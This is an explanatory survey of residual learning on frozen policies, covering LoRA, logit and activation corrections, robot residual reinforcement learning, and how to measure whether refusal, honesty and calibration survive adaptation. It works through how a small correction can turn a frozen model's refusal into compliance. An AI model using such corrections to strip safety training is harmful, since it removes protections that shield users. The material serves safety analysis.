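# Learning only a residual on a frozen aligned policy, and what it preserves

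## What does it mean to learn only a residual on a frozen policy?

Residual learning on a frozen policy adapts a trained model or controller without changing it. Engineers train a second component, usually much smaller, whose output corrects the original's. This correction, the residual, supplies the part of the desired behaviour that the original lacks. Two groups of roboticists proposed the method in 2018, and language model researchers now use several closely related methods.

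Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to admit what they do not know. Further training for another purpose may undo some of that good conduct, even when the new data are harmless. Freezing the original model and learning only a correction to it is relevant to AI safety because it might preserve that conduct, depending on what exactly stays unchanged.

### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

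A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation, called a state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. A reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its reward.

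A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. (Lambert notes that training from human feedback usually treats the whole reply as one action. This makes little difference, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.) The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

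Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so the change contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for GPT-3. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposes low-rank adaptation, which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a second matrix to add to it. The second matrix is a product BA of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the original. A square matrix of side 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 update to it needs about 98,000. By adapting only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, with rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file they stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

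### Where the correction enters

The oldest place is the action. In the notation of Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, slightly simplified, the robot executes

a = π(s) + f(s),

where π is the fixed base policy, s the state and f the learned correction. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, used the same sum on a real arm, with a hand-designed controller as π. Suppose the base policy commands a speed of 0.30 m/s and the residual adds 0.02. The motors receive 0.32 m/s. An engineer can read the size of that change in physical units before anything moves, which is a real convenience, though small corrections accumulate: held for ten seconds, this one carries the robot 20 centimetres further than the base policy would have.

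In a language model the nearest equivalent is to correct the logits. If z is the list of base logits and c the list of corrections, the new next-token probabilities are

p = softmax(z + c).

The correction can come from a small network trained for the purpose or from other models. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) subtracted a small model's logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, then added the difference to the logits of a much larger untuned model.

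A correction can also enter deeper, among the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an output). LoRA belongs here. A layer that used to compute W₀x from its input x now computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

A still simpler version adds a fixed vector δ to a layer's output h, giving h′ = h + δ. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains such a vector with all the model's weights frozen. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier method that needs no training. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, scales the difference and adds it back in. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rank-1 LoRA is also an injected vector, but one whose strength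 varies with the input.

Unlike the other corrections, a correction inside the network passes through later frozen layers, so its size is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Meral and colleagues added the same vectors for every prompt given to an image generator and got improvements specific to each prompt, because the frozen layers mixed the constant shift with activations that depended on the prompt. Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers of language models but worse near the output. They suspect that too few layers remain there to adapt a constant vector to the context.

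Last, the correction can wait until the answer is complete. A second model reads the question x and the original answer y, and writes a revised answer y′. The probability of a given revision is then

π′(y′ | x) = Σ μ(y′ | y, x) · π(y | x),

summed over all the answers y that the original model π might have written, with μ as the reviser. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, who built such a system, describe its operation as copy and correct. There is no addition of numbers here, and "residual" has become an analogy, but the arrangement is recognisably the same. It also works on a model that a company offers only through an interface, with weights and logits out of reach.

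In all four cases, designers tend to start with a correction that does nothing. Silver and colleagues set the last layer of their residual network to zero. Hu and colleagues start the matrix B at zero, so the update BA is also zero. Ji and colleagues first train the reviser to copy answers unchanged. The combined policy therefore behaves like the base policy before the main training starts, exactly in the first two of these examples and approximately in the third, but this is not guaranteed once that training begins.

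### Frozen weights and frozen behaviour

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, with logits 2 and 0. The first token opens a refusal of a dangerous request, and the second opens a compliant answer. Softmax gives the refusal token a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If a residual adds −3 to the first logit, the logits become −1 and 0, and the probability of refusing falls to 0.27. A system that always picks the likelier token would then switch from refusing to complying.

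The base model's weights have not changed, and it still computes the same 2 and 0 as before. But the user interacts with the combination of the base model and the correction, so freezing the weights does not guarantee that the outputs stay the same. A correction of −10 instead of −3 would lower the probability of refusal to about 3 in 10,000, and a suitable correction can set it to any value strictly between 0 and 1.

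The point holds well beyond toy cases. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) writes out an identity that looks trivial:

tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits).

Every fine-tuned model with the same vocabulary is therefore equivalent to the frozen base plus some correction to its logits. This includes a model whose weights have all changed and that has lost all of its aligned behavior, so the additive form alone does not rule out such a model. Any protection must come from restricting how large the correction can be, how it is trained, or what it can represent.

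LoRA also keeps its base frozen, although many people think of it as a form of fine-tuning. W₀ never changes, and subtracting BA restores the original weights. But the entries of B and A can grow without limit, and so can the change in the layer's output along the directions they span. According to Hu and colleagues, LoRA roughly recovers the expressive power of full fine-tuning when it is applied to all the weight matrices with a high enough rank. In a small experiment in Kishore's *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026), a LoRA trained to fix a model's mistakes on a narrow exam lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 125 to 64 correct answers out of 200, even though the original weights stayed frozen.

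A low parameter count is weak evidence that a residual will preserve a frozen policy's safety training. Cai and colleagues took language models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and trained one fixed vector per chosen layer to make the unimproved model imitate them. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain. Meral and colleagues used a similar method on six image models and recovered between 90% and 96% of the reward gain. On one base model, their vectors had 0.29 million parameters, while the LoRA they imitated had 18.8 million. Both experiments measured improvements in skill, and neither tested refusals. They do show that a tiny correction can redirect a lot of behaviour when the frozen model already has the abilities it draws on. The vectors of Cai and colleagues did much worse at imitating models that had not come from reinforcement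 learning, so their expressive power was limited, but there is no evidence that this limit would protect a model's safety training.

Liu and colleagues used a logit correction solely to redirect the base model. Their untuned 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text on 67% of the prompts in a toxicity test, and on none with the correction. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, over 99.7% of the corrected model's solutions put the final answer after four hash symbols, a convention that only the small tuned model had learned. The base model would almost never have chosen those tokens without the correction. The correction made the model less toxic here, but the same method could make a model more toxic.

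*Side-Tuning* (Zhang, Sax and colleagues, 2019) gives an early and clear argument that a frozen base forgets nothing. It combines a base network B with a trainable side network S as R(x) = B(x) ⊕ S(x), where ⊕ stands for some way to combine the two. The paper observes that this method cannot degrade performance on the base task, because it never updates the base. In the experiments, a system learned ten or twelve image tasks in turn, with a new side network for each. Its error on earlier tasks stayed flat, whereas error rose for methods that overwrote the shared weights.

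The claim is correct, but it depends on the system going back to the old side network, or to the base alone, when an old task returns. A deployed chatbot with a correction for legal drafting does not switch the correction off when a user asks how to make a poison. Side-tuning's guarantee that the original can be recovered is useful, but it doesn't cover how the system behaves while the correction is running. Zhang and colleagues preferred to combine the base B and the side network S in a weighted average, αB(x) + (1 − α)S(x), with α learned. At α = 0 the base drops out and, if the side network began as a copy of it, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

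### How far one policy lies from another

If behaviour can drift while weights stand still, one needs a measure of the drift in behaviour. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Swapping the two distributions can change the value. In the two-token example, the divergence of the corrected policy from the base is 1.01 nats, and that of the base from the corrected policy is 0.83.

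Papers disagree somewhat on how well this number predicts lost behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets of its other abilities, regardless of the training algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting.

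A low average divergence can also hide a rare safety failure. If a residual leaves the policy unchanged on 999 of 1,000 prompts and shifts it by 1.01 nats on the other, the average divergence is only about 0.001 nats, but the refusal is lost if that one prompt is the dangerous request above.

### Safety and honesty as things to measure

Checking whether "safe and honest behaviour" survived requires turning it into a set of scores. Dispositions, meaning stable tendencies across situations, are what matter, and five of them can be measured.

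Researchers most often test refusal of harmful requests, scored as the share of such requests that the model declines. A related score, the share of the model's replies that a separate classifier judges harmful, is not simply the reverse of the first. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared the two after fine-tuning in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* and found that they did not correspond. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies, and in 92% of those disagreements the reply contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier rated it safe. A fall in refusals can therefore overstate the rise in harmful replies.

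The classifier also makes mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions and found that some then answered dangerous requests with a single letter, which the classifier often marked as unsafe. Those models had lost the ability to reply, so their answers don't show a change in their values. Testers also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

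The next disposition is the absence of broad misbehaviour. Training a model on narrow harmful data can make it give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The measure is how often the model gives such answers to ordinary questions far from the training data.

The other three are forms of honesty. The first is truthful answering. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, which most tests conflate. It pressures a model to assert something false, then queries it three times without pressure about the same fact to establish its belief. Honesty is agreement between statement and belief, and accuracy is agreement between belief and fact, so a model can be honest and wrong. A residual that taught the model false facts would reduce only its accuracy, while one that taught it to please the user might reduce its honesty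 without changing its knowledge.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard measures of calibration, both better when lower. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence has a squared gap of 0.81, and one given at 50% has a squared gap of 0.25. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that calibration was worse on kinds of question outside the training distribution.

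The last behavior is admitting ignorance. *BeHonest* (2024) tests it by asking questions that no model could answer, such as whether humanity will ever discover alien life, and counting how often the model declines. As with refusals, a model that claimed ignorance of everything would score perfectly, so Li and colleagues want the model to decline often on unanswerable questions and rarely on questions it can answer.

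All five scores should be read alongside the task gain, which is how much the adaptation improved the task it was for, because a residual of zero preserves every disposition perfectly but is useless. In Kishore's experiment, a logit correction on the same frozen model left the general knowledge score unchanged, while the LoRA lost 61 answers. But the correction also got only 32 of the 60 exam questions right, compared with 50 for the LoRA, and all 60 had appeared in the training data. The LoRA may have done more damage partly because it had learned more.

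## How do robots learn corrections to a fixed controller, and what is kept?

Residual learning began as a way to improve robot controllers that almost worked. Engineers can write a good controller for free motion by hand because the problem is mostly geometry. Contact is harder because friction and small shifts in an object's position are difficult to model. Reinforcement learning can handle contact, but learning from scratch takes a lot of trial and error, and some mistakes damage hardware. In 2018, two groups combined hand-written controllers with reinforcement learning and judged the result by whether the robot finished its task. Most later work has also measured task success, so it gives only limited evidence about what else is preserved from the original controller.

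### The controller becomes part of the environment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses a very simple base controller. Its command is

π(s) = −k · (x − x*),

where x is the gripper's position, x* is the goal and k sets how hard the controller pulls towards it. The value of k is 1 for the two horizontal directions and 0.3 for the vertical, so the gripper centres itself above the socket before it has come all the way down. From 5 cm above, it arrives in about ten time steps. But the formula contains nothing about contact. If the plug catches on the rim, the controller keeps pushing, and the learned residual has to supply whatever sideways movement frees it.

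Johannink and colleagues similarly trained a residual to correct a hand-built controller. Their robot had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, with or without the residual. When the experimenters turned the blocks at random by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the residual. Training took about three hours on the real arm. The residual had learned to nudge the blocks into place, which is hard to program by hand.

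In another experiment, Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to the robot's commands, and the residual learned to compensate for it. But a residual that can cancel a fault in the base controller can also cancel something the base does right, if the reward favours that. The researchers also point out that a well-designed base controller makes the arm's position error shrink exponentially if the learned part is neglected, so the mathematical guarantee covers only the base.

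Silver and colleagues gave the method its general form. Besides states, actions and rewards, a decision process has a transition rule T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Now fix a base policy π and define a second process with the same states and rewards but a new rule:

T_π(s, a, s′) = T(s, π(s) + a, s′).

In state s, the learner chooses a correction a, and the robot executes π(s) + a, where π is the fixed base controller. To the learner, the base is part of the environment, so any standard algorithm can train the residual. The base can be a hand-written program or a planner because the algorithm never needs to differentiate it.

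In this construction, the rewards are those of the original task, with no term for matching π, so nothing in the basic method favours keeping the base's behaviour. Residual Q-learning, a different method, adds such a term. The learned policy matches the base where doing so earns reward, or where training has not yet changed its behaviour.

Silver and colleagues started the residual at zero to avoid making a good base controller worse. Their algorithm trains the residual as an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Each update shifts the residual toward actions with higher critic scores. However, a new critic's scores are close to noise, so early updates can push the residual away from zero in a harmful direction, even if the base controller was perfect.

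Their remedy was a "burn-in" period, during which the residual stayed at zero, so the robot ran on the base controller alone, and only the critic learned until its error fell below a threshold. Success still dropped early in training, then recovered and surpassed that of the base controller. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller but did not change the overall training time.

Across the six simulated tasks, the base controller ranged from needing small repairs to failing almost completely. A controller tuned to push an ordinary block succeeded about 45% of the time with a block that had roughly a fifth of the friction, often shoving it off the table. Adding a residual raised the success rate to 100%. In a harder task, the robot had to drag a block towards itself with a hook while its sensors gave noisy readings. The base succeeded about 15% of the time and the corrected policy about 80%,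 while learning from scratch made no progress. Little of a base this poor is worth preserving, but Silver and colleagues say it gives the learner "hints" about where to explore.

### Correcting a policy learned from demonstrations

Preservation matters more when the base is a trained network with a range of useful behaviour. Such a network is usually trained by behaviour cloning, in which it learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021) cloned a base policy from camera images, froze it, and trained a residual on top. The residual took as input the base's proposed action and the visual features the base had learned.

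The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with base policies that succeeded between about 30% and 90% of the time. Success rates fell only slightly, if at all, when training began. The corrected policies were more reliable and finished in 21% less time on average, about two seconds per attempt, while staying within the simulator's speed limits. The extra speed is welcome on a production line, but an operator may have wanted to keep a slow, careful manner.

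Alakuijala and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the cloned network directly, a comparison few papers make. When they let all the weights change, success fell to nearly 0%, even with very small learning rates. Updates from the untrained critic destroyed the visual features it shared with the actor, and the robot then collected no more useful experience. When they froze the visual features and tuned only the last layers, door-opening success rose from 75% to 97.9% in one case, but on most tasks the tuned policy never beat the cloned one.

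This result is evidence against one fragile way of fine-tuning. An untrained critic caused the damage, and Alakuijala and colleagues suggest pre-training the critic as a possible remedy, though they had not tried it. The lost skill was also the one being trained, so the experiment does not show whether a residual protects skills that the new reward does not cover.

*From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to furniture assembly. The base of its system, ResiP, is a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The base learned from 50 demonstrations per task. It plans 32 actions at a time and executes eight before taking a new observation. At ten actions per second, it runs for 0.8 seconds without feedback, so it cannot correct for a table leg that slips in the gripper during that time.

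ResiP freezes this planner and adds a small network that observes the scene every 0.1 seconds and corrects the next planned action. The small network's outputs start near zero, and it learns from a reward of 1 given each time two parts reach the right relative position. The table gives success rates in simulation when the parts start close to their usual places (within 1.5 cm in each horizontal direction for the furniture tasks).

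| Task | Diffusion base | Diffusion base with residual | Simpler network | Simpler network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach one table leg | 54% | 98% | 45% | 70% |
| Round table | 12% | 94% | 5% | 38% |
| Lamp | 7% | 97% | 8% | 32% |
| Hang a mug on a rack | 26% | 88% | 21% | 23% |
| Peg in hole | 5% | 99% | 2% | 4% |
| Two-armed insertion | 33% | 93% | 7% | 30% |

Each figure comes from 1,024 attempts with the best saved version of each policy, which slightly inflates every result, but the gaps are far too large for that to matter. Standard reinforcement learning is unstable on diffusion models, so Ankile and colleagues produced the fine-tuned policy in the last column from a simpler and usually weaker network that also planned in blocks. The fair comparison on the one-leg task is therefore between the residual policy's rise from 54% to 98% and the fine-tuned policy's rise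 from 45% to 70%. Another baseline used the diffusion base, sampling several plans and picking the one with the highest estimated value, and reached 57%.

Frequent feedback accounts for only part of ResiP's advantage. A version of the residual that corrected a whole block of actions at once still succeeded 92% of the time on the one-leg task. But the step-by-step version withstood disturbances better. When the experimenters applied random forces to the parts, its success rate fell by 12 percentage points, while the rates of the policies that worked in blocks fell by 19 to 26.

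Ankile and colleagues write that a frozen base "preserves the pre-trained capabilities". This is true of the base when it runs alone, but their videos show the combined policy doing things the base had never learned. All the demonstrations grasped the foot of the round table from above its centre, but the corrected robot sometimes grasped it from the side when the centre was out of reach. This made the robot more capable, and it also shows that small corrections at each step can add up to a new strategy.

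When parts started up to 5 cm away, success fell to between 70% and 77% on the three furniture tasks, partly because the base's plan was then too far off for local corrections to repair. The policy used on the real robot no longer had a frozen base. The residual needed exact object positions, which only the simulator supplies, so Ankile and colleagues trained a new camera-based network to imitate the combined policy. Trained on recordings of the combined policy and 40 real demonstrations, this network assembled the leg in 5 or 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 or 3 for a network trained on the real demonstrations alone.

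### Keeping the correction small

None of these designs stops the residual from growing until it dominates the base. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Policy Decorator* and added two limits.

The first restricts the size of the correction. The residual network's raw output passes through a squashing function that keeps it between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies the result by a constant α. Each component of the correction therefore lies in (−α, α). The second limit introduces the correction gradually. During training, the robot executes

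π(s) + f(s) with probability ε, and π(s) alone otherwise,

where ε rises steadily from 0 to 1 over H time steps. If H is 100,000, then at step 25,000 about a quarter of the robot's actions include a correction. By the end, all of them do.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot stacked cubes, inserted a peg with 3 mm of clearance, turned unfamiliar faucets or pushed unfamiliar chairs. In the other four, a five-fingered hand opened a door, hammered a nail, turned a pen or moved a ball. A Behavior Transformer base policy began with success rates from 15% on the peg task to 78% on the door task. With exact object positions as input, the bounded residual raised its success rate to close to 100% on all eight tasks. The residual brought a diffusion policy to a similar level on the six tasks where that policy had room to improve.

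Without the two limits, a residual improved the diffusion policy on three of those six tasks but did badly with the Behavior Transformer. Yuan and colleagues explain that random corrections early in training knocked the robot off course so often that it never received a reward, and that later the residual often grew larger than the base's action and destroyed the base's behaviour. This is the clearest evidence from robotics that adding to a frozen policy does not by itself preserve it. When Yuan and colleagues tested every combination of the components on two tasks, they found that the bound was essential and that the gradual schedule mainly made learning more efficient.

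The best bound, α, depended on the task. Final success was similar for values from 0.03 to 0.1 when stacking cubes, and from 0.1 to 0.5 when pushing chairs. A bound that was too small could leave the robot unable to fix its mistakes, and one that was too large slowed learning. Introducing the correction too quickly could cause complete failure, while introducing it slowly only made training longer. Yuan and colleagues chose these settings for success and speed of learning. On one version of the pen task they set α to 0.8, which lets the residual reverse a base command, for example from 0.5 to −0.3.

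They also report that the corrected robots keep the smooth motion of the demonstrations, while robots trained purely by reinforcement learning move jerkily. The evidence is a set of videos and one histogram of 1,000 actions sampled from a single state in the cube-stacking task. The base's actions formed two clusters, meaning it had two distinct ways to proceed, and both clusters remained after the correction.

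To see why this is plausible, suppose a base policy passes an obstacle on the left with a command of −0.5 or on the right with +0.5. A correction of at most 0.1 keeps the two routes clearly separate, while a correction of 0.6 could turn one into the other. Limiting the size of corrections does not guarantee smoothness, because α does not limit how fast they change. With α at 0.2, the correction could swing from +0.2 to −0.2 between one step and the next. The videos suggest that this did not happen much, but Yuan and colleagues give no numerical measure of smoothness to confirm it.

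Their comparisons with fine-tuning need some care too, because the fine-tuned policies used LoRA, which also froze most of their original weights. Fine-tuning mostly failed, again largely because of untrained critics. After 100 updates, a policy that had stacked cubes well could still grasp the cube but no longer place it accurately, and after 200 it struggled to grasp it. Training the critic first, the remedy that Silver and colleagues used for residuals, made fine-tuning unstable here. But when the base policy ran the first 120 steps of the faucet task and learning covered only the rest, fine-tuning reached 100% success. The failures therefore depended on long tasks with rare rewards and were not an inevitable result of changing the policy itself.

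### Humanoids and vision-language-action models

Recent work has applied the method to larger robots and larger base policies. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a residual directly on a real wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. Their system, ResFiT, reuses old experience many times and needed about 1/200 as many simulated steps as an earlier residual method. On the real robot, 15 minutes of practice raised the success rate for picking up a woolly ball from 14% to 64%, and about 76 minutes raised the rate for passing a package between its hands from 23% to 64%. The evaluators compared the old and new policies without knowing which was which.

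Ankile, Jiang and colleagues call the frozen base an "implicit safety constraint". Policies they trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They do not quantify the aggressiveness, and the robot also had force limits and collision checks separate from the base. They add that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies. This is slightly at odds with the new grasps in ResiP, although a sideways grasp may not count as fundamentally different.

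*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) corrected a model-predictive controller for a walking humanoid. This kind of controller repeatedly uses a physical model of the robot to plan a short way ahead, then executes the start of the plan. A network adds its own torques 100 times a second. In simulation, the controller alone failed when commanded to move at 2.25 m/s while turning sharply, because the robot collided with itself. With the network's corrections, the robot stayed upright. It also handled uneven ground and gaits that were not used in training.

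Jeon and colleagues describe the learned torques as "generally antagonistic" to the base controller's torques, especially just before a foot touched the ground. The residual was improving the robot's walk partly by working against the base controller. This matters for safety because the planner applies joint and friction limits to its own plan, but the correction is added afterwards, so those checks do not cover the total torque sent to the motors.

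The largest bases are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot actions. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing such a model and training a separate residual for each task. The team used most of the precautions from earlier work: a bound that changes over time, an initial period of running the base alone, and a critic trained in advance. Success still fell at first as the residual moved away from the base, but the corrected policies ended with success rates above 95% on each of more than 120 tasks.

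Xiao and colleagues then recorded the corrected robots at work and fine-tuned the original model on the recordings, so the deployed model no longer had the frozen base's weights. They used the residual to produce good training data, much as in ResiP. On a standard set of simulated tasks, fine-tuning raised one model's average success from 91.8% to 99.2% and another's from 93.4% to 97.2%.

Other recent systems keep the base frozen after deployment. *Dejavu* (2025) adds a residual that looks up similar past experiences before correcting the model. Replacing this residual with a network that ignored the base's action lowered the success rate, so the base's action was still useful. In *Res-HIL* (2026), people step in where the base fails, and the residual learns from their corrections.

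### Success on the new task and on the old ones

To test preservation directly, experimenters could take a robot policy that can already do ten tasks and adapt it to an eleventh, once with a residual and once by full fine-tuning. They would stop both training runs at the same success rate on the new task, then test the first ten tasks with the residual still switched on, since switching it off trivially restores the original policy.

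The robot studies mostly did not test whether the base controller keeps its other skills when a correction is added. Alakuijala and colleagues compared the two methods only on the task being trained. ResFiT was well suited to this test, because its base had learned to pick up four different objects and its residual then trained only on the woolly ball. The published results give the improvement on the ball but no success rates for the other three objects with the residual running. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on recordings from 10% of a set of 90 tasks, and it succeeded in 24.4% of attempts at the rest. That result measures how well new skills transfer to other tasks, not whether old skills are kept, and the model's base was no longer frozen.

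Research on vision-language-action models gives more direct evidence about lost abilities, although it concerns changes inside the network rather than corrections to its actions. *MAPS* (2025) reviews several studies in which training on robot actions damaged what a model had learned from images and text. In one, the image encoder lost much of its detailed information about depth. In others, the models attended to irrelevant parts of the scene or became too sensitive to the wording of an instruction. Freezing parts of the model helped reduce this damage.

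*Actions as Language* (2025) suggests that the training data also matter. It describes robot movements in ordinary language, so that the new data resemble what the model already knows, and then trains with LoRA alone. The model kept its core ability to answer questions about images, and in over 800 trials on real robots it could handle new tasks and instructions in several languages. The result supports small updates to a frozen model, but only when combined with this change in the data.

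Some evidence suggests that robots can sometimes keep old skills without a separate residual. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models on one task after another with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting of the earlier tasks. Removing any one of three features of the training brought back severe forgetting. The paper links the retention to the training's tendency to keep the new policy close to the old one in KL divergence. If that explanation is right, a policy can keep its skills because its behaviour has changed little, even without a frozen copy of the old policy underneath.

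## What happens when the robot's fixed policy is wrong?

Staying close to an existing policy helps only where that policy is good. A robot's controller may assume the wrong mass, reach for the wrong bowl, or have no sensible response to a state its demonstrations never covered. The harm depends on how closely the learner must follow the controller, and control theory offers a simple way to set this.

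### Mixing the learned action with a prior

Prior-regularized control holds a learned controller near a given one, called the prior, through a penalty or a mixing rule. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule

u(s) = 1/(1 + λ) · u_learned(s) + λ/(1 + λ) · u_prior(s).

Both controllers propose a complete action, and the robot executes the weighted average. The prior has no influence at λ = 0 and has 80% of the weight at λ = 4. If the learned controller proposes an acceleration of 1.0 and the prior proposes 0, the robot accelerates at 0.2 when λ = 4. A penalty on distance from the prior's proposal can give the same result, because the average minimises the squared distance from the learned proposal plus λ times the squared distance from the prior's.

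Raising the weight λ reduces variance but increases bias. Variance is how much the controller differs between training runs because of random starting weights and samples. The prior is the same in every run, so mixing it in multiplies the variance by (1/(1 + λ))², which is 1/25 at λ = 4. Bias is the distance that remains from the best controller after training. Even if the learned part converged to the best action, the average would lie λ/(1 + λ) of the way from that action to the prior. This bias is small if the prior is nearly right and large if it is badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of this form, although their proof averages the two policies' probabilities, while the controller averages their actions.

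The learner can also offset the prior's error by proposing a larger action than it needs. If the best acceleration is 1.0, the prior proposes 0 and the mixing weight λ is 4, a learned proposal of 5.0 results in an executed acceleration of 1.0. Training favours that proposal because the reward depends on the executed action. The mixing weight therefore restrains the learner only if something else limits its proposals.

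That limit is one of the conditions of the paper's stability result. The result also requires a prior of a special kind, an H∞ controller, which engineers design to withstand the worst disturbance. Cheng and colleagues treat the learner as one more disturbance. Their proof follows a quantity V(s) = sᵀPs, which resembles energy: it is zero at the desired state and grows with distance from it. The prior drains V at a rate that grows with the square of the distance, while the learner and errors in the model can add to V only in proportion to the distance. Far enough out, the draining wins. V falls whenever

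‖s‖ > (1/σ) · ( 2‖P‖·D + 2‖PB‖·E/(1 + λ) ),

where σ measures the prior's robustness, D is the largest model error, E is the largest gap between the learned and prior actions, and B describes how actions move the state. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the state moves into the remaining region and stays there. Suppose model error contributes 0.1 to the region's radius and the learner contributes 0.5 at λ = 0. Raising λ to 4 shrinks the radius from 0.6 to 0.2, but no value of λ brings it below 0.1.

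The prior must stabilise the system, and D and E must hold, throughout the area considered. Even then, stability means only that the state stays near a chosen point, so a stable robot can still be holding the wrong cup.

Cheng and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole and computed the prior from a model whose mass and length were off by about 60%. A λ of about 4 gave the best results. Smaller values made training erratic, and larger ones made it consistent but limited improvement. The cart stayed within a region that shrank as λ grew, as the theorem predicts. The other tests used a racing simulator and recorded data from cars on a public road, so the method never controlled a physical machine.

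Cheng and colleagues also let λ vary, giving the prior more weight in states where the learner predicted future rewards badly. This worked well in their tests, but the weighting depends only on the learner's uncertainty, so the prior gets more weight even in states where neither controller knows what to do. They leave open how bad a prior can be before it stops helping.

### The wrong object or the wrong plan

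A small correction cannot easily change the base policy's target. Suppose the base policy moves the gripper towards a point x* with velocity −k(x − x*), and the residual adds a constant velocity c. The gripper comes to rest where the two cancel, at x* + c/k. If k is 1 per second and c is 0.02 m/s, it stops 2 cm from the base policy's target, however long the correction lasts. If the correct bowl is 20 cm from that target, the correction must be ten times larger, and the residual then determines which bowl the gripper reaches.

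In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks with instructions new to the models, and one annotator sorted the 133 failing combinations of instruction and model. In about half, the robot misread a spatial reference, for example taking "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle of the row. In almost a quarter, it picked the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one directly, and in 5% to 7% it abandoned the second step of a plan. The robot had the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move in only 22% or 23% of each model's failures.

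For that last group, a person watched a failure and wrote one sentence, which a language model turned into a brief addition to the frozen policy's actions. After the team moved the base of a real arm, these additions raised success from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new one. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30. A learned residual might do better than these fixed additions because it can react to the scene, but it would have to supply the missing steps of the plan.

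A bounded residual works better when it can rely on the base policy to choose the target. In *VLaRL*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiplied the residual's output by 0.10 before adding it to the action of a frozen vision-language-action model. The base model interpreted the instruction while the residual improved the contact. They trained the residual entirely in simulation, then tested it on a real arm with two base models and four tasks. Success rose in all eight combinations of task and model, for example from 22.5% to 50.0% for one model on a block-pushing task.

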